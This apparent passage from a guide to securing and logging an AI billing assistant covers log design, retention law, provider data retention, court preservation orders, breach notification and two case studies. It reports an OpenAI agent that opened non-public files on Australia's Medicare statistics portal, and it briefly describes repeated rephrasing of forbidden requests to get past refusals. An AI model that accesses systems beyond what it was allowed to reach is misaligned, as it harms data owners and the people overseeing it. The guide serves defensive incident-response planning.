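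Deleting an old entry would also break the chain. To avoid this, the supplier can start a new chain each day for each retention period and delete the whole chain when that period ends. For content, the chain should contain only the hash of the encrypted text, so that the supplier can delete a conversation without breaking the chain.

A chain cannot show that an entry was never written. The enforcement point should therefore log each refund before passing it on, then add the result. If it cannot write to the log, it should block the refund. Each night, software can compare the log with the payment system's own list of refunds, since every refund should appear in both.

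According to Surapani and colleagues, a digital signature can show that the holder of a key approved an action, but not that the person understood and intended the exact result. They consider that second problem unsolved. The supplier should at least keep the values shown on the approval screen. Standards offer little help so far. Booth and colleagues' NIST paper lists tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and intent, tied to a human authorisation, among its open questions.

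### What the law requires

The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. It sets no fixed periods, so the supplier has to choose them and be able to justify them. Customers can also request a copy of their data, including logged conversations, and ask the supplier to erase it. The supplier may refuse to erase what it needs for a legal claim, so it can keep the record of a disputed refund but not every conversation with that customer.

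The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

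The supplier's assistant is probably not high-risk, because it explains bills and pays small refunds. That could change if it began to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Surapani and colleagues note that a system with a listed use can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. They add that the Act requires results, such as traceability, but does not prescribe a technical design. The supplier's 12 months of event data would exceed the six-month minimum, but it would have to check that this data alone made the system's decisions traceable.

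### Copies at the model's host

The supplier's deletion schedule does not reach the copies at the company that hosts its model. These are the published terms of two large providers:

| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Prompts, answers and the results of automatic checks for abuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection against harm requires it |
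| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Nothing after it has processed the request, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Until review and reporting of those images |
| Anthropic's API, standard terms | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days, or longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law |
| Anthropic's API, zero data retention | No stored prompts or responses for most models | Not applicable |
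| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, on any platform | Prompts and outputs, even for customers who had zero data retention | 30 days, or longer for flagged content or legal reasons |

OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* set out the standard retention terms. Some features also store data such as uploaded files for as long as the customer uses them. The terms for staff tools can differ sharply. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of staff sessions in apps such as Claude Code, unless the organisation has set its own limit. A supplier that deletes its debugging logs after 14 days could easily overlook these transcripts.

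Anthropic and OpenAI now differ on zero data retention for their most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request sent in the hope that one will work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) accepts that patterns across requests matter but proposes another way to find them. Automated systems would examine conversations in storage that the customer controls, or that the customer has encrypted with its own keys, and would send OpenAI only the type of problem found.

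OpenAI was still testing this design with early customers and planned to begin a wider release in September. Its announcement gives no figures on how much misuse the design detects, so readers can't tell from it whether a provider needs readable copies. The electricity supplier can avoid the question by choosing a model that allows zero data retention, since explaining bills hardly needs the most capable one. The supplier's own log would then be the only record of a conversation, so it could not get a missing record from the host.

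### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users had deleted or make them anonymous. OpenAI's later answers did not say whether it had done so or would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws called for deletion.

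According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the API on standard terms, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein declined to narrow the order. He reasoned that some users might delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

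The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October, ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

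The publishers later obtained some conversations as well. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce the results. It keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Some users in the sample may still be identifiable from what they wrote.

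If the electricity supplier had used OpenAI's API on standard terms, the order would have covered about 450,000 of its conversations over those four and a half months. If the supplier had told customers in April that the host deleted their messages after 30 days, that statement would have become false by June. A zero-retention agreement would have kept the conversations out of the order only if the supplier had signed it beforehand. The supplier's privacy notice should also say that a court can extend any retention period.

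The supplier may receive such an order for its own logs. Its software should be able to suspend deletion for chosen accounts, dates or types of event while everything else expires on schedule. A company that can already do this has a better argument for a narrow order than one that can only keep or delete everything.

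## Responding when a secret or personal data has leaked

Some leaks will get past permissions, filters and approvals. The harm they do depends on how soon someone notices and whether that person knows whom to tell.

### Noticing a leak

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks real but gives access to nothing and that no program uses. The supplier can put one in the assistant's settings file and another in the content store, with an alarm that goes off when anyone tries to use either. If every decoy is different, the alarm also shows which place leaked. False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy. But the alarm won't go off if an attacker copies only bank details, never tries the decoy, or instead gets the assistant to misuse its own access.

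Monitoring tool calls fills part of this gap. A customer's conversation should open only her own account, so code can raise an alert when it requests another. Alerts based on quantity, such as one for a staff login that opens far more accounts than usual, need a threshold. If harmless behaviour triggers an alert in 0.1% of the supplier's 100,000 monthly conversations, staff receive 100 false alerts a month. At 1% they receive 1,000 and may stop reading them. A thief who works slowly can stay below the threshold, and no alert goes off if every tool call was correct but the answer went to the wrong person.

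Customers are the most likely to notice when a chat shows them someone else's data, but a customer whose bank number appeared on a stranger's screen will not know about it. The supplier should put a "report a problem" button next to the chat and have it alert a person directly, so that reports do not depend on the model recognising them.

### The order of work

1. Confirm the leak. Staff compare the reported text with the account records and find the conversation in the log.
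2. Stop the affected tool, or the whole assistant if the cause is unclear, with a switch in ordinary code.
3. Revoke every exposed credential, including refresh tokens, and check that the old ones no longer work.
4. Preserve the evidence by copying the logs, memory notes, saved answers and software version, and by suspending their deletion.
5. Find every copy of the leaked data.
6. Establish whose data leaked and who received it.
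7. Notify the people and authorities who need to know.
8. Restore the service with narrower access than before.

The steps overlap, and a legal deadline may already be running while staff are still looking for copies. If someone reports a working password, the supplier should revoke it before checking the rest of the report, since replacing it unnecessarily takes little effort. The supplier should also revoke the credential before preserving evidence, because a thief can keep using it while staff copy files, and revoking it does not erase the logs. Rebuilding a server does destroy evidence, so staff should copy the server first.

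The supplier cannot revoke a bank account number in the same way, because the customer would have to open a new account. It usually has to warn her and watch for misuse instead.

### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting a conversation removes it from the history, but other systems may already have copied its contents.

| Where a copy may remain | How the supplier finds it | How the supplier removes it |
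|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that cite the conversation | Deletes the notes and any summaries based on them |
| Search index | Passages from files or case notes that contain the data | Deletes each passage and its vector |
| Saved answers | A search of the cache | Empties the cache |
| Logs and backups | The conversation's reference number | Destroys the conversation's encryption key once no one needs the evidence |
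| Model's host, mail and search services | The supplier's record of what it sent them | Asks for deletion or waits for the retention period to end |
| The person who received the data | The record of answers and emails | Asks the person to delete it and confirm |

Searching for the leaked number will miss copies in another form, such as a vector, a keyed hash or a photograph, so staff should also trace where the original message went. In emails about the incident, they should give the conversation's reference number, because pasting in the leaked number creates more copies.

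### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The timeline combines the published accounts of Google's threat researchers and of Salesloft, which hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate.

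| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder has access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloads material from its code repositories and adds a guest user |
| Before the August thefts | The intruder enters Drift's cloud systems and takes access tokens for customers' integrations |
| 8 to 18 August | The thieves use the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems |
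| 9 August | They use tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google publishes its first account |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft reached beyond Salesforce and tells customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |
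| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. It believed the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the text stolen from its customer support cases and replaced them all. A decoy key planted in those cases might have raised an alarm if the thieves had tried it.

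The first revocation covered only Salesforce, and the warning about the other connections came eight days later. A company that uses such a service should keep a list of every system the service connects to, so it can cancel all the tokens itself without waiting for the vendor to work out the extent of a theft.

If the thieves had held only access tokens that expired after ten minutes, they would have had to return to Drift's systems repeatedly for new ones during the ten days of exports. Short lifetimes would have helped much less if the thieves also had refresh tokens. Even then, tokens with narrower permissions would have limited what they could take. A website chat tool may need to create a contact or look up a visitor's company, but it rarely needs to read the text of support cases, where customers had pasted their passwords.

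### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI's statement that the information included "aggregate health statistics and internal file names", and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released in November, show how long the news took to reach the people who needed it. The intervals below use the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

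| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, by 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | 29 days |
| The email arrives | Someone at the agency reads it | 35 hours |
| Someone reads it | The agency takes the portal offline | 4 days |
| The email arrives | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | 9 days |

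OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia confirmed the problem on its second day of checking, and a short warning in August would have let it start almost a month earlier. OpenAI had some reason to check first, since a false report wastes the recipient's time and it had found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs. But its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

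OpenAI's choice of address delayed the response further. It wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The agency then rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable for the data involved but may have slowed reports to senior officials. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the case as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent, which was a reason to tell senior officials however little the agent had taken.

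IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit which found that, between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It has not released the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so the public does not know what the review found had gone wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying was currently at their discretion.

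The parliamentary inquiry later published 46 recommendations. *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, says they include clear reporting deadlines and a bar on regulators penalising a company on the basis of what it is required to disclose. Without that bar, a company that fears a fine has a reason to keep investigating instead of reporting, but the bar could also let a careless company off lightly. The committee would therefore let regulators investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they find. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

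OpenAI says it has already become faster. According to Infobae, Kwon said real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

The electricity supplier can learn from both organisations. Any notice sent to its incident address should trigger a call to the duty manager, whatever the hour, and its vendor contracts should include that address. Staff should also escalate any incident whose cause they do not understand, even if the damage looks small.

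### Who must tell whom

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Each company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. The supplier is the controller for its customers' data, and the company that hosts its model is normally a processor.

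| Company | Whom it tells | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor working for the model's host | The host | Without undue delay |
| Model's host, or a tool vendor working for the supplier | The supplier | Without undue delay after becoming aware of the breach |
| Supplier | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Supplier | The affected customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is likely to be high |

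Article 33 of the GDPR sets out companies' duties to each other and to the authority, and Article 34 sets out the duty to tell the people affected. A payment company often decides for itself how to use payment data, and is then a controller with its own duty to notify.

The EDPB's guidelines treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and allow a short investigation first. When a processor discovers the breach, the controller becomes aware when the processor tells it. If a host waited three weeks to report a breach, the supplier's 72 hours would start only then, but customers would go unwarned in the meantime. "Without undue delay" is vague, so the supplier should set a specific limit in its contracts, such as 24 hours.

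The notice to the authority describes the kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records, a contact person, the likely consequences and the measures taken. If the supplier does not yet have all this information, it can send it in stages. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why. The supplier must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report. It may not have to contact customers individually if encryption made the data unreadable, if later measures removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

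In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that only high-risk breaches be reported to the authority, within 96 hours, so the supplier should check which rules apply when it writes its plan.

These articles cover only personal data. If the payment system's password leaked but nobody used it to reach customer records, the supplier would not have to notify the authority, though it should tell the payment company. Rules like these would probably not require a notice in the Medicare case, since OpenAI found no access to personal information. A separate duty to report AI incidents would cover such cases.

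### The first 72 hours after a wrong bank number

Suppose a customer asks at 16:40 on a Friday which bank account his refund will go to. The assistant gives him someone else's name and account number, and he presses the report button. A software update the day before had started saving answers about individual accounts in the shared cache. To be safe, the supplier counts its 72 hours from his report, so they end at 16:40 on Monday.

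| Time since the report | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 minutes | A call-centre worker compares the number with his account and finds the answer in the log | The leak is real, and the answer came from the cache |
| 30 to 60 minutes | The duty manager switches off the cache | The assistant can still explain bills, but more slowly |
| 1 to 3 hours | Security staff copy the cache, the logs and the software version, and suspend their deletion | No credential leaked, so there is nothing to revoke |
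| 3 to 20 hours | Staff trace every saved answer and everyone who received it | Nine customers' bank numbers reached twelve other people |
| 20 to 24 hours | The supplier sends the authority a first notice | The notice gives the cause, the approximate numbers and the steps so far |
| 24 to 48 hours | Staff phone the nine customers and ask the twelve recipients to delete the answers | Ten recipients confirm that they have done so |
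| 48 to 72 hours | Developers correct the cache, and the supplier sends the authority a second notice | The service is ready to restart, and the notice mentions the two recipients who have not replied |

The decision to notify the authority is fairly easy. The EDPB's guidelines include a similar example, in which a bank sends a customer someone else's statement. They advise telling the authority, and also the people affected if the risk to them is high. A thief with a name and bank number could attempt a direct debit or make a fraudulent call sound convincing. Whether that is a high risk is debatable, but phoning the nine customers takes little time. Staff can advise them to look for unfamiliar direct debits, which EU payment rules generally let customers dispute for up to 13 months. Call-centre staff should also stop accepting those nine bank numbers as proof of identity.

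Before switching the cache back on, the supplier empties it and corrects the code so that the cache again stores no answers based on account records. The account tool now gives the model only the last four digits of a bank number, which is enough for customers to recognise their own accounts. Before each software update goes live, the same question is sent from two test accounts with different bank numbers, and the update is released only if each account receives its own answer.
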